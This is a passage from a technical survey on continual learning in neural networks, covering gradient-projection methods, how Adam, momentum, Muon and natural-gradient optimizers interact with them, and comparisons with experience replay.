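| Gemma-2 9B, biomedical tasks | 48.2 | 50.9 | −9.1 | +11.8 |

O-LoRA reduced forgetting in all three cases, but the overall benefit ranged from 3 to 25 points. On the biomedical tasks, it also learned less well, which cancelled out most of the benefit of forgetting less. The unprotected runs used a single adapter of rank 256 for all tasks, so some of the differences may come from the adapters' design rather than the orthogonality penalty.

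### Choosing the directions before training

In *InfLoRA*, Liang and Li (2024) build GPM's protection into the adapter. Before each task, they choose the matrix B so that it maps the main input directions of earlier tasks to zero. They then freeze B and train only A.

To see why this works, let G be the gradient that the full weight matrix would have. The gradient for A is GBᵀ, so a gradient step on A changes the product AB by

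−ηGBᵀB

If the rows of B are perpendicular and have length 1, multiplying by BᵀB projects each row of G onto the directions in B. Training A therefore has the same effect as projecting the full gradient at every step, without a separate projection. The weight change stays within these directions whichever optimizer updates A.

To choose B, InfLoRA passes the new task's data through the network and collects each layer's inputs. It removes the part of these inputs in the protected subspace, applies an SVD to the remainder and uses the r strongest directions as the rows of B. In the GPM example, the protected direction was (1, 1, 0)/√2 and the new input was (2, 0, 1). The remainder is (1, −1, 1), so B = (1, −1, 1)/√3. The first gradient step on A then makes the same weight change as GPM's projected step.

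Each InfLoRA training step takes slightly less computation than a step with an ordinary adapter, because B needs no gradient. However, InfLoRA also makes a pass over the new data and computes one SVD per layer before each task, then updates the protected subspace afterwards. For each layer, it stores either the protected directions or the free ones. If it always keeps the smaller set, a layer with 4,096 inputs needs at most 2,048 directions. The two adapted matrices in each layer can share a set if they receive the same input, as the query and value matrices in attention do. For 32 layers, the stored directions then take up at most 537 MB in 16-bit numbers, regardless of the number of tasks.

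Liang and Li tested InfLoRA on ViT-B/16, an image model with about 86 million parameters. They divided the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renderings of objects, into 10 or 20 tasks and gave the model no task labels at test time. InfLoRA reached 75.7% accuracy with 10 tasks and 71.0% with 20, compared with 71.9% and 67.3% for the best earlier methods. Joint training reached 81.1%.

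They also compared four ways of choosing B. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

| Directions in B | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.4 | 56.2 |
| Main directions of the new inputs | 57.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, outside the protected subspace | 74.6 | 68.8 |
| Main directions of the new inputs, outside the protected subspace | 75.7 | 71.0 |

Most of the benefit came from avoiding the old tasks' directions. When B could overlap with the protected subspace, using the new task's main directions worked worse than using random ones, probably because old and new images share many of their strongest input directions.

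KeepLoRA changes this procedure by choosing the directions from the new task's gradient at the first training step instead of from the task's inputs. It also avoids the strongest directions of the pretrained weights, to protect what the model knew before the first task. As in InfLoRA, the matrix applied to the input stays frozen, so training steps need no separate projection. Storing the protected directions for a layer with d inputs takes at most d² numbers, or about 1.1 GB at 16 bits per number for the 32 layers of the example.

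Luo and colleagues tested the method on CLIP, using 11 image collections and about 1 million adapter parameters. They measured final accuracy on all collections and accuracy on collections the model had not yet trained on.

| Matrix that reads the input | Collections not yet trained on | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained (ordinary adapter) | 58.3 | 59.4 |
| Frozen, random | 63.9 | 69.5 |
| Frozen, from the new gradient | 65.0 | 75.4 |
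| The same, avoiding the main directions of the pretrained weights | 65.9 | 76.5 |
| The same, avoiding old tasks' input directions | 68.1 | 86.1 |
| The same, avoiding both | 69.0 | 86.1 |

Freezing a random matrix raised final accuracy by 10 points, and avoiding old input directions added almost 11 more. Protecting the pretrained weights' main directions helped much less. Although it was meant to preserve performance on new collections, it did this less well than avoiding old input directions. O-LoRA reached a final accuracy of 78.3%, and InfLoRA reached 85.2%, slightly below KeepLoRA.

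KeepLoRA also outperformed O-LoRA on LLaVA, a language model that accepts images as input. After five tasks in specialist fields such as medicine and finance, average accuracy was 64.4% with KeepLoRA, 56.1% with O-LoRA and 54.5% with an ordinary adapter. On a second benchmark of six tasks, the scores were 67.8%, 64.1% and 61.4%. These comparisons did not include InfLoRA.

### Low-rank projection when all weights train

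Low-rank projection can also save memory without adapters. GaLore, as *CGaLore* (2026) describes it, applies an SVD to each weight matrix's gradient and keeps only the strongest directions. The optimizer stores less state because it works on this compressed gradient, but the update still applies to the full weight matrix. GaLore reuses the same directions for many steps to avoid repeating the SVD at each one.

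GaLore, which is not designed to prevent forgetting, keeps the strongest directions of the new gradient, whether or not old tasks depend on them. InfLoRA's results with the main directions of new inputs suggest that this could even increase forgetting.

Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2025), in *Sculpting Subspaces*, use an SVD of the weights to decide which parts of the gradient to block. Before each task, they factor every weight matrix and treat its largest singular directions as important to earlier tasks. Let the columns of U be the important output directions and those of V the important input directions. The method replaces the gradient G with

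G − UUᵀGVVᵀ

Nayak and colleagues protect more directions in layers whose outputs point in nearly the same direction as their inputs, measuring this similarity on data from the previous task. They aim to avoid directions of high curvature, but finding these takes too much computation for a large model. They use the weights' singular directions as a proxy, citing evidence that large singular values go along with high curvature.

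The formula is looser than its description, which says that updates stay orthogonal to the important directions. The formula removes only changes that connect an important input direction to an important output direction. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, only the first of each is important, and every entry of G is 1. The projection sets one entry to zero and leaves the other three, so the update would still change the second output for an old input (1, 0). GPM would block both entries that multiply the first input, so the layer's output for (1, 0) would not change.

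The method stores no directions between tasks, because it can recompute them from the current weights. During training, it has to keep U and V available or recompute them. If it protects half of the directions in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, U and V together take as much space as the weights. Protecting a whole 7-billion-parameter model this way adds about 14 GB to the 112 GB that ordinary training with Adam needs. Projecting at every step takes about 6% of the arithmetic for a batch of 32,000 tokens.

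Nayak and colleagues report average accuracy up to 7% higher than O-LoRA's in experiments with T5-large and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Their method trains all the weights, which gives it more capacity to learn than a small adapter, so the gain may not come from better protection against forgetting. KeepLoRA's results on CLIP also suggest that the main directions of the weights are a poor substitute for those of old inputs. But KeepLoRA's weight directions came only from the pretrained model, whereas Nayak and colleagues repeat the SVD before every task, so theirs also reflect what the model has learned since.

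## Combining projection with Adam and other optimizers

The guarantees of projection methods assume that the parameters move by exactly −η times the projected gradient. Plain gradient descent does this, but developers usually train large models with Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately. The rescaled step can conflict with an old task even when the projected gradient does not.

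### How Adam undoes a projection

As Kingma and Ba (2014) explain in *Adam*, the optimizer keeps two running averages for every parameter, m for its gradient and v for its squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ_new = θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Typical values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ at step t to get m̂ and v̂. Dividing m̂ by √v̂ makes each entry roughly ±1, as *VectorAdam for Rotation Equivariant Geometry Optimization* (2022) notes, so the learning rate sets the step size whatever the scale of the gradient.

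Adam's normalization cancels any protection that only shrinks a gradient entry. Suppose a parameter's gradient is always 0.4. Both m̂ and √v̂ are then 0.4, and the parameter moves by η at every step. If a method halves the entry to protect an old task, both become 0.2 and the parameter still moves by η. *Unit Scaling* (2023) gives the general rule that, with ε = 0, multiplying an entry by the same positive number throughout training does not change Adam's steps. Removing the entry completely does work, but leaving even 1% of it restores the full step.

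If the halving starts midway through training, the protection works for a while because Adam's average of squared gradients adapts slowly. If the gradient is otherwise constant, the step first shrinks to about half its original size, then recovers to 69% after 1,000 steps and 93% after 3,000.

Adam can also turn a gradient that satisfies the projection constraint into a step that violates it. On the first step, m̂ = g and v̂ = g², so only the signs of the gradient's components matter. In the worked example for A-GEM, the projected gradient was (−0.4, 0.8, 1), whose inner product with the reference gradient (0.8, 0.4, 0) is zero. Adam turns it into (−1, 1, 1), whose inner product with the reference gradient is −0.4, so with η = 0.1 the average old loss rises by 0.04. The unprojected gradient (−1, 0.5, 1) has the same signs, so Adam would have taken the same step without the projection.

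On later steps the entries are no longer exactly ±1, but Adam still scales them by different amounts, so an inner product of zero rarely stays zero. Methods such as InfLoRA avoid this problem by freezing a basis and training only coefficients within it.

### Momentum and weight decay

The first average also contains old gradients, which may conflict with the current reference gradient. Suppose m is (−1, 0.5, 1) when a conflict appears, and A-GEM then adds its projected gradient (−0.4, 0.8, 1) with a weight of 0.1. The new average is (−0.94, 0.53, 1). Its inner product with the reference gradient is −0.54, compared with −0.6 before, so the projection has removed only a tenth of the conflict. Any optimizer that uses momentum has this problem. A fixed protected subspace causes less trouble if training clears the momentum when a new task begins, because an average of permitted gradients is also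 permitted.

Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every step. It is usually applied separately from the gradient, so projecting the gradient does not prevent this shrinkage. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, each weight loses 0.001% per step, or about 10% over 10,000 steps. A linear layer's outputs for old inputs shrink by the same 10%, even if projection blocks every other change to them.

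### Which average should receive the projected gradient?

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, measured the first of these problems in language models. They studied projections that remove a share α of the gradient along protected directions, leaving 1 − α. The second average then shrinks by (1 − α)² along these directions, and its square root by 1 − α. The effective learning rate there should therefore rise by a factor of

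1 / (1 − α)

When both of Adam's averages use the projected gradient, the denominator shrinks too, which exactly cancels the intended reduction. A proposed fix uses the projected gradient in the first average but the original gradient in the second, so the denominator no longer shrinks.

In most of their experiments, they trained HOPE, a language model with 256 million parameters, on text from eight domains in sequence. The tables give the forgetting measure F, for which lower is better.

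| Share removed (α) | Predicted rise in learning rate | Measured rise | Forgetting, ordinary projection | Forgetting, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 1.47 | 10.6 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.14 | 11.0 | 9.1 |
| 0.7 | 3.33 | 3.52 | 11.7 | 8.7 |
| 0.8 | 5.00 | 5.38 | 12.2 | 8.6 |

The measured rise is within 8% of the prediction. With ordinary projection, removing more of the gradient made forgetting worse, which the formula does not explain. If the two effects cancel exactly, α should make no difference.

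A two-by-two test with α = 0.5 separated the roles of the two averages.

| First average receives | Second average receives | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Original gradient | Original gradient | 12.6 |
| Original gradient | Projected gradient | 12.1 |
| Projected gradient | Projected gradient | 11.0 |
| Projected gradient | Original gradient | 9.1 |

Ordinary projection achieved less than half the reduction of the repaired version. The second row is doubtful because another table in the same paper gives 13.4 for what seems to be the same combination. The higher figure fits the theory better, since shrinking the denominator but not the gradient should enlarge the harmful steps.

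Hu and colleagues then always used the projected gradient for the first average and changed only the second. The table's learning-rate ratio compares the effective learning rate along protected directions with that of the repaired method.

| Second average | Learning-rate ratio | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| From the projected gradient | 2.11 | 11.0 |
| From the original gradient, multiplied by 0.25 | 2.07 | 10.8 |
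| 75% original and 25% projected | 1.63 | 9.9 |
| From the original gradient, multiplied by 0.90 | 1.11 | 9.5 |
| From the projected gradient, multiplied by about 4.3 | 1.08 | 9.4 |
| From the original gradient | 1.00 | 9.1 |

Forgetting rises with the ratio throughout. Correcting the learning rate closed about 80% of the gap between ordinary and repaired projection, which is good evidence that the denominator causes most of the gap. The model adapted to new domains equally well in every version, so slower learning doesn't explain the reduced forgetting. However, some of the ratios are puzzling. By the paper's formula, the 75/25 mixture should give a ratio of about 1.11, not 1.63.

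The repair also reduced forgetting with other optimizers, from 10.8 to 9.0 with AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, and from 10.6 to 9.3 with AdaFactor, which stores the second average in compressed form. Gradient descent with momentum has no second average, so the repair should make no difference, yet forgetting fell from 11.8 to 10.9. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the first average, but the repaired and unrepaired versions are supposed to treat that average the same way. Some of the gain with Adam may therefore also have another cause.

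Keeping the original new-task gradient in the second average also helps replay and penalty methods. It reduced forgetting from 10.9 to 9.7 for an EWC-style penalty, and from 9.8 to 8.7 for replay with 0.5% of the old data. The replay result is slightly below the 9.1 for repaired projection.

### When new tasks resemble old ones

The repair can do harm if much of the new gradient lies in the protected directions. Hu and colleagues built a stream of eight domains where this overlap is high and compared several methods on it, including Adam-NSCL, a projection method that protects old input directions, and FOPNG, a natural-gradient method explained below.

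| Method | Forgetting |
|---|---|
| Plain training | 13.2 |
| FOPNG | 12.8 |
| Adam-NSCL | 12.5 |
| Ordinary projection, fixed strength | 12.6 |
| Ordinary projection, adaptive strength | 10.8 |
| Replay with 0.5% of old data | 11.6 |
| Repaired projection, fixed strength | 14.1 |
| Repaired projection, adaptive strength | 9.4 |

With fixed strength, the repaired version did worse than no protection. A likely reason is that similar tasks need many of the same directions, so effective protection blocks useful shared updates and pushes learning into directions that the small stored subspace doesn't cover.

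The adaptive version measures the share s of the gradient's squared length that lies in the protected subspace. It averages s over recent steps and sets

α = 0.5 × (1 − s)

It removes half of the protected component when s is near zero, but only 24% at s = 0.52, the median in the high-overlap stream.

Adaptive strength matters more than the repair in this setting. Adding adaptive strength to ordinary projection reduced forgetting by 1.8, while adding only the repair increased forgetting by 1.5. With adaptive strength in place, the repair reduced forgetting by a further 1.4. FOPNG and Adam-NSCL ran without adaptive strength, so comparing them with the final method overstates the effect of the repair.

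A second test varied the overlap by mixing old text into the new domain. With no mixing, plain training had a forgetting score of 12.6, and fixed-strength projection reduced it to 8.8, or to 8.2 with the repair. When 80% of the new data came from the old domain, plain training scored only 6.9, so projection had little forgetting left to prevent. Fixed strength raised the score to 13.1, or to 12.2 with the repair, while adaptive strength gave 7.1, or 6.4 with the repair.

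Only 2.6% of the transitions in Hu and colleagues' ordinary streams had an overlap above 0.5, compared with 70.4% in their constructed high-overlap stream, although they argue that the constructed stream lies within the range of real data. A longer, ordinary stream of 16 domains is more relevant in practice. Forgetting on that stream was 10.2 with the full method, 12.8 with replay, 14.7 with FOPNG and 15.0 with Adam-NSCL.

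The experiments cover models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters. The largest, Llama-2-7B, was tested on TRACE, a sequence of eight varied language tasks, with only rank-16 adapters trained. Its average accuracy was 46.5% with plain training, 51.9% with ordinary projection and 55.4% with the repaired projection. Replaying 5% of the old data gave 54.8% and slightly less forgetting than the repaired projection (9.4 against 10.5). The repair added less than 2% to training time.

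Hu and colleagues describe their formula as a diagnostic because it treats a protected direction like a single parameter, while Adam scales every parameter separately. They also name four limits. The method requires knowing roughly when tasks change. They tested it only on Adam, its close relatives and gradient descent with momentum. The method can preserve unsafe or outdated behavior along with useful knowledge. They also have no results for very large models, or for adapters at the scale of 1 to 7 billion parameters.

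### Projecting the optimizer's step

The repair corrects the size of the denominator but doesn't guarantee an orthogonal final step. A more direct solution is to project the step after the optimizer computes it. *Visual Prompt Tuning in Null Space for Continual Learning* (2024) does this for prompts, small trainable vectors that adapt a frozen image model. In the A-GEM example, projecting Adam's step (−1, 1, 1) gives (−0.6, 1.2, 1), which is orthogonal to the reference gradient.

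However, the corrected step no longer always lowers the new task's loss. For example, if g = (1, −0.1) and g_ref = (−2, 1), Adam's first step direction is (1, −1), and projecting it gives (−0.2, −0.4). The projected direction's inner product with g is −0.16, so the step raises that loss.

A projection that takes Adam's scaling into account avoids this. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the factors 1 / (√v̂ + ε), with v̂ computed from unprojected gradients. When Adam's step conflicts with g_ref, the corrected direction is

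z = D(g − ((g_ref · Dg) / (g_ref · Dg_ref)) g_ref)

This z is orthogonal to g_ref and, to first order, never raises the new loss. In the last example, z is about (0.57, 1.14), and its inner product with g is +0.46. With momentum, the average m replaces g, so the guarantee about the new loss holds only to the extent that m matches the current gradient.

Keeping the two signals apart also helps outside projection. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) adds a loss term that helps the network keep learning. Its optimizer, AdamO, leaves this term's gradient out of both of Adam's running averages and applies it in a separate step, as AdamW does with weight decay.

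### Natural-gradient versions

The natural gradient replaces Adam's diagonal scaling with one based on the Fisher matrix F, which measures how strongly each small parameter change affects the output probabilities. The step direction is F⁻¹g, which takes larger steps along directions that hardly affect the outputs and smaller steps along directions that affect them strongly.

*ONG* (Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati, 2025) combines this with orthogonal gradient descent. It multiplies each new gradient by F⁻¹ and then removes the components along stored directions. To keep the computation manageable, it approximates F by treating each layer separately. The table gives accuracy (in percent) and forgetting (in percentage points) after 15 MNIST tasks.

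| Method | Permuted MNIST, accuracy | Permuted MNIST, forgetting | Rotated MNIST, accuracy | Rotated MNIST, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGD | 82.7 | 4.2 | 77.7 | 16.1 |
| ONG | 32.5 | 58.7 | 69.1 | 28.7 |

ONG learned new tasks well, reaching 96.4% on the last permuted task compared with OGD's 93.4%, but it protected old ones poorly. Yadav and colleagues suspect that an ordinary projection doesn't suit natural gradients.

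A more specific cause is that ONG also multiplies the stored gradients by F⁻¹. Suppose F is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, and an old output has the gradient (1, 1). ONG stores (1, 0.25), so it permits a step along (1, −4). This step has an inner product of −3 with the actual gradient, so it changes the old output.

FOPNG, the method in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, builds the Fisher matrix into the projection. Let the columns of A be the stored gradients multiplied by the old tasks' Fisher matrix, and let F be the Fisher matrix of the new task. The update direction is

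F⁻¹(g − A(AᵀF⁻¹A)⁻¹Aᵀg)

FOPNG then scales this vector so that every step changes the output probabilities by about the same amount.

The published formula does not make the update fully orthogonal to A, although the paper describes it as orthogonal. The last factor would have to be AᵀF⁻¹g instead of Aᵀg. With the same F as before, A = (1, 1) and g = (−1, 0.5), the published formula gives (−0.6, 0.225), whose inner product with A is −0.375. The corrected formula gives (−0.3, 0.3), whose inner product with A is zero. Without projection, the inner product would be −0.875, so the published formula removes a little over half of the conflict in this example.

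FOPNG stores 80 full gradients per task, so it has the same storage problem as OGD in large models. It uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which it recomputes every epoch. Training took 40% to 80% longer than with EWC or OGD, and the time grows with the number of tasks. On small networks, FOPNG was more accurate than OGD on Rotated MNIST, Split MNIST, Split CIFAR-10 and Split CIFAR-100, but did poorly on Permuted MNIST. The natural gradient without projection did poorly on most benchmarks, so the projection helps considerably despite the flaw in the formula.

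### Projection with Muon

Muon is an optimizer for weight matrices. It keeps a running sum B of past gradients, with singular value decomposition B = UΣVᵀ, and steps along −UVᵀ. This sets all the singular values to 1, so a few strong directions can't dominate the update. Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, called Newton–Schulz iterations, to avoid computing an exact decomposition.

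GPM's protection still holds when Muon replaces the update B = UΣVᵀ with UVᵀ, because if every row of B is orthogonal to the protected input directions, so is every row of UVᵀ. A constraint on the inner product with a whole gradient matrix may not hold. For example, suppose B is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and an old task's gradient C is diagonal with entries 1 and −2, so their inner product is zero. Muon turns B into the identity matrix, whose inner product with C is −1, so the step raises the old task's loss.

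Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Muon-OGD*, include the constraints when choosing the step. They look for the update Δ that lowers the new loss fastest, subject to a limit η on its largest singular value and an inner product of zero with each protected matrix C_i. The solution has the form

Δ = −η × sign(B + Σ λ_i C_i)

where the matrix sign of UΣVᵀ is UVᵀ. The algorithm starts from the previous step's multipliers λ_i and adjusts them once or twice before each update:

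λ_i ← λ_i − η_λ ⟨C_i, sign(B + Σ λ_j C_j)⟩

In the example, the best permitted step is −η times the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.5. One or two adjustments generally satisfy the constraints only approximately.

Each adjustment needs another round of Newton–Schulz iterations. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, five iterations take about 20 × 4,096³ operations, or 14% of the arithmetic needed to train that layer on a batch of 100,000 tokens. The percentage falls as batches get larger.

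Lu and colleagues take their protected directions from the singular vectors of the weights, as Nayak and colleagues do. The table shows final average accuracy in percent.

| Method | T5-large, standard benchmark | T5-large, 15 tasks | LLaMA-2-7B, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 | 41.3 |
| Nayak and colleagues' method | 75.9 | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| Muon-OGD | 78.9 | 72.0 | 49.4 |

On TRACE, backward transfer was −4.7 points with Muon-OGD and −7.1 with Nayak and colleagues' method. The results depend heavily on the step size η_λ. In one order of the 15 tasks, accuracy was 72.2% at the best step size, 67.3% at a third of that size and 66.5% at five thirds of it.

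The comparison also leaves out Muon without constraints, so Muon itself might account for much of the gain. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) included this baseline in *FOGO*, where they trained an image network on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in sequence, with no old examples.

| Optimizer | Accuracy | Forgetting | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 83.3% | 15.5 | 7.5 minutes |
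| Muon | 87.8% | 9.4 | 8.2 minutes |
| FOGO | 87.9% | 6.8 | 9.8 minutes |

FOGO adds a compressed memory of past update directions to Muon and reduces the new update's components along those directions. Switching from Adam to Muon provided almost all of the gain in accuracy and about 70% of the reduction in forgetting.

FOGO has a stricter version for sequences that never revisit old tasks. It stores a protected subspace for each layer and projects the update twice, once during the calculation and again just before applying it. On ten tasks of Split CIFAR-100, it reached 72.1% accuracy, compared with 70.7% for GPM, with about the same memory. It still does not apply the projection to weight decay.

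### Checking the actual parameter change

With any of these combinations, the vector to test is the change the optimizer makes to the parameters, not the gradient it receives. Save the parameters before a step and let the optimizer apply everything, including momentum, rescaling and weight decay. Then compute

Δ = θ_new − θ_old

and its inner product with the reference gradient at the old parameters. To first order, g_ref · Δ is the change in the old loss, so it should be zero or negative. In the A-GEM example with Adam and η = 0.1, Δ is (0.1, −0.1, −0.1) and the result is +0.04, although the projected gradient passed its own test. For a protected subspace, the equivalent check is the share of Δ's squared length that lies within it, which should be close to zero.

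If the inner product of the optimizer's parameter update Δ and the reference gradient is positive, the update increases the loss on old examples to first order. GEM and A-GEM already have the reference gradient, so checking this adds only one inner product and a temporary copy of the parameters. Other methods need a pass over some old examples, but they can run the check once every few hundred steps. If the inner product is usually positive, projecting Δ itself removes the first-order increase in loss.

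Curvature can still raise the old loss when the check gives zero. Nguyen and colleagues show that a rise is certain only if g_ref · Δ exceeds half the maximum curvature times the squared length of Δ. Measuring the old loss on held-out examples before and after a step also captures the effect of curvature. The researchers did this while training on images from ten classes, five of them rare, and found that single steps raised the loss on the rare classes by up to 0.10.

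## Testing whether projection is worth its cost compared with replay

Experience replay is the baseline that GEM and A-GEM have to beat, because it uses the same stored examples and needs no more computation. At every step, A-GEM computes a gradient on stored examples, g_ref, but uses it only to correct the new task's gradient, g, whereas replay trains on the stored examples directly. If the new and stored batches are the same size, a replay step follows the average of g and g_ref, which it can compute in a single pass over the combined batch.

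### Two ways to combine the same gradients

In the A-GEM example, g = (−1, 0.5, 1) and g_ref = (0.8, 0.4, 0), so their average is (−0.1, 0.45, 0.5). Averaging halves the weight of g, so the table also shows replay with twice the learning rate. The changes in loss are first-order values for η = 0.1.

| Update | Vector | First old task | Second old task | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM | (−0.4, 0.8, 1) | +0.04 | −0.04 | −0.18 |
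| Replay | (−0.1, 0.45, 0.5) | +0.01 | −0.03 | −0.083 |
| Replay, doubled learning rate | (−0.2, 0.9, 1) | +0.02 | −0.06 | −0.165 |

With the doubled rate, replay harms the first old task half as much as A-GEM does and helps the second one more. It makes only 8% less progress than A-GEM on the new task.

The methods differ in how much weight they give g_ref relative to g. Replay always gives it a weight of 1. A-GEM gives it 0.75 in this example and zero whenever the gradients don't conflict, so on those steps the model learns nothing from the stored examples.

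A-GEM protects old tasks better than replay when g_ref is very short, as it often is at the start of a new task. If both old gradients in the example were a tenth as long, A-GEM would raise the weight to 7.5 and still hold the average old loss constant, while replay would prevent only 13% of the increase in that loss. This advantage has not shown up in practice. De Lange and colleagues found larger drops in old-task accuracy after task switches with GEM than with replay.

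### Replay against A-GEM on image tasks

*On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* compared projection with replay on four benchmarks, with a single pass over each task. Each step used ten new and ten stored images. The table gives final average accuracy in percent for the smallest memory (one example per class) and the largest (10 to 15 per class).

| Benchmark | A-GEM, smallest | Replay (ring buffer), smallest | A-GEM, largest | Replay (ring buffer), largest | Replay (reservoir), largest |
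|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 62.1 | 70.2 | 66.0 | 79.4 | 79.8 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 54.9 | 56.2 | 63.1 | 64.3 | 68.5 |
| Split miniImageNet | 48.2 | 49.0 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 61.3 |
| Bird photographs (Split CUB) | 62.1 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |

A ring buffer reserves the same number of slots for every class. Reservoir sampling gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in memory, so early tasks can fill the memory until later ones arrive.

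The paper reports that replay's lead over A-GEM on CIFAR-100 is 1.7 points with one example per class and more than 5 with thirteen, using the best version of replay at each memory size. With a ring buffer, the leads are 1.3 and 1.2 points, less than the spread between runs. Reservoir sampling produced the lead of more than 5 points, but with one example per class it reached 53.1%, slightly below A-GEM, because it sometimes dropped the examples of early classes. The paper lists only one version of A-GEM, so part of the larger lead may come from how replay filled its memory.

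Replay's lead is much clearer on Permuted MNIST and the bird photographs, where it reaches about 13 points with the largest memory and a ring buffer. With ten times as many stored examples, A-GEM gained only 0.4 points on the birds, while replay gained 10.5. Guo and colleagues also found that, with larger reference batches, simply adding the two gradients beat A-GEM by 1.3 to 17.6 points. Replay was also faster on CIFAR-100, taking 116 seconds compared with 230 for A-GEM.

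*On Tiny Episodic Memories* explains this as underfitting by A-GEM, which fits the stored examples more slowly than replay does, even though memorizing them need not do harm while the network also trains on a new task. The evidence comes from two Rotated MNIST tasks, with ten images stored from the first. The table shows percent accuracy on the first task.

| Angle between tasks | New examples seen | Replay, stored images | Replay, test images | A-GEM, stored images | A-GEM, test images |
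|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1,000 | 100 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 82.5 |
| 10° | 20,000 | 100 | 91.6 | 100 | 91.5 |
| 90° | 1,000 | 100 | 69.4 | 73.3 | 52.1 |
| 90° | 20,000 | 100 | 33.4 | 100 | 33.0 |

After 1,000 new examples, A-GEM was less accurate than replay on both the stored and the test images, as the explanation predicts. After 20,000, both methods had memorized the ten stored images, and their test accuracies were almost equal. At 90 degrees, both had forgotten most of the first task by then. Replay therefore had an advantage in this experiment only when training was short, and neither method can preserve a very different task for long with one stored image per digit.

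### Adding projection to replay

Projection can also correct a replay gradient. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* tested this in a pre-registered experiment, for which the researchers fixed their hypotheses and design in advance. They first combined the new and old gradients as

g_joint = (1/t) g + (1 − 1/t) g_old

where t is the number of tasks so far, including the current one. They then projected g_joint with the rule of either GEM or A-GEM.

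The networks got no task labels at test time, and the memory held 100 examples per class. The table gives results in percent, averaged over five seeds, for training with several passes over each task. "Lowest" is the lowest accuracy an old task reached at any step after its own training, averaged over the old tasks.

| Benchmark | Replay, final | Replay, lowest | With A-GEM, final | With A-GEM, lowest | With GEM, final | With GEM, lowest |
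|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST, 3 tasks | 91.9 | 83.1 | 91.8 | 82.5 | 93.7 | 84.1 |
| Domain CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 48.6 | 33.2 | 48.6 | 34.0 | 23.9 | 7.2 |
| Split CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 22.8 | 12.4 | 22.4 | 12.1 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| Split miniImageNet, 20 tasks | 16.9 | 8.6 | 16.9 | 8.3 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

A-GEM made no clear difference, and the formula for g_joint explains why. Its inner product with g_old is negative only if

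g · g_old < −(t − 1) ‖g_old‖²

When A-GEM is combined with replay, it makes a correction on the tenth task only if the conflict between the new and old gradients is more than nine times the squared length of the old gradient. In single-pass training on Domain CIFAR-100, A-GEM never made a correction, so the combination was identical to plain replay.

GEM helped on Rotated MNIST but caused a collapse on the other three benchmarks. The collapse may be weaker evidence against projection in general than it looks, because the researchers chose the learning rates that worked best for replay alone, and these may have been too high for GEM. They also attribute part of the difference between GEM and A-GEM to one of GEM's settings, presumably the margin γ, which adds at least half of every old gradient to each corrected step.

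Keeping more old data does not prevent the temporary drop in accuracy that motivated the experiment. Even with all old data in memory, accuracy on old tasks in Domain CIFAR-100 fell as low as 42.9% before ending at 52.4%. A better way of taking each gradient step could therefore still improve on replay, but neither projection rule reliably provided one.

### Gradient alignment in language model pre-training

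Gradient alignment tries to make future conflicts less likely instead of correcting each one. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) combines it with replay, following a method that Riemer and colleagues had developed for small networks. It uses Reptile, an algorithm that lets training run for k steps and then moves the parameters part of the way back:

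θ ← θ_start + ε(θ − θ_start)

To see how this can align gradients, consider two steps of size β on batches 1 and 2. After the first step, the gradient of the second batch is about g_2 − βH_2g_1, where H_2 is that batch's Hessian. Averaged over both orders of the batches, the total move is

−β(g_1 + g_2) + ½β² ∇(g_1 · g_2)

The last term moves the parameters toward a point where the two gradients agree more. Ordinary training has this term too, but Reptile strengthens it by combining large individual steps with a small overall move. The experiments used k = 500 and ε = 0.1, so the model kept a tenth of its movement over each 500 steps. The derivation assumes a few small steps of plain gradient descent, so it is at best a rough guide to 500 steps with AdamW.

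The researchers trained Llama-style models with 99 million to 5.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each of English, French and German, in that order. They kept all old text on disk, and replayed examples made up 0%, 25% or 50% of each batch. The table shows the average loss over the three languages at the end of training, and how much the English loss rose after English training ended.

| Training | 560 million parameters, final loss | 560 million, rise in English loss | 5.7 billion parameters, final loss | 5.7 billion, rise in English loss |
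|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 2.90 | 0.90 | 1.47 | 0.10 |
| 25% replay | 2.40 | 0.63 | 1.08 | 0.10 |
| 50% replay | 2.29 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Reptile only | 2.78 | 0.90 | 1.33 | 0.20 |
| 25% replay and Reptile | 2.35 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| 50% replay and Reptile | 1.90 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

(The paper prints 2.24 for the final loss of the smaller model with 50% replay and Reptile, but the three losses it lists average 1.90.)

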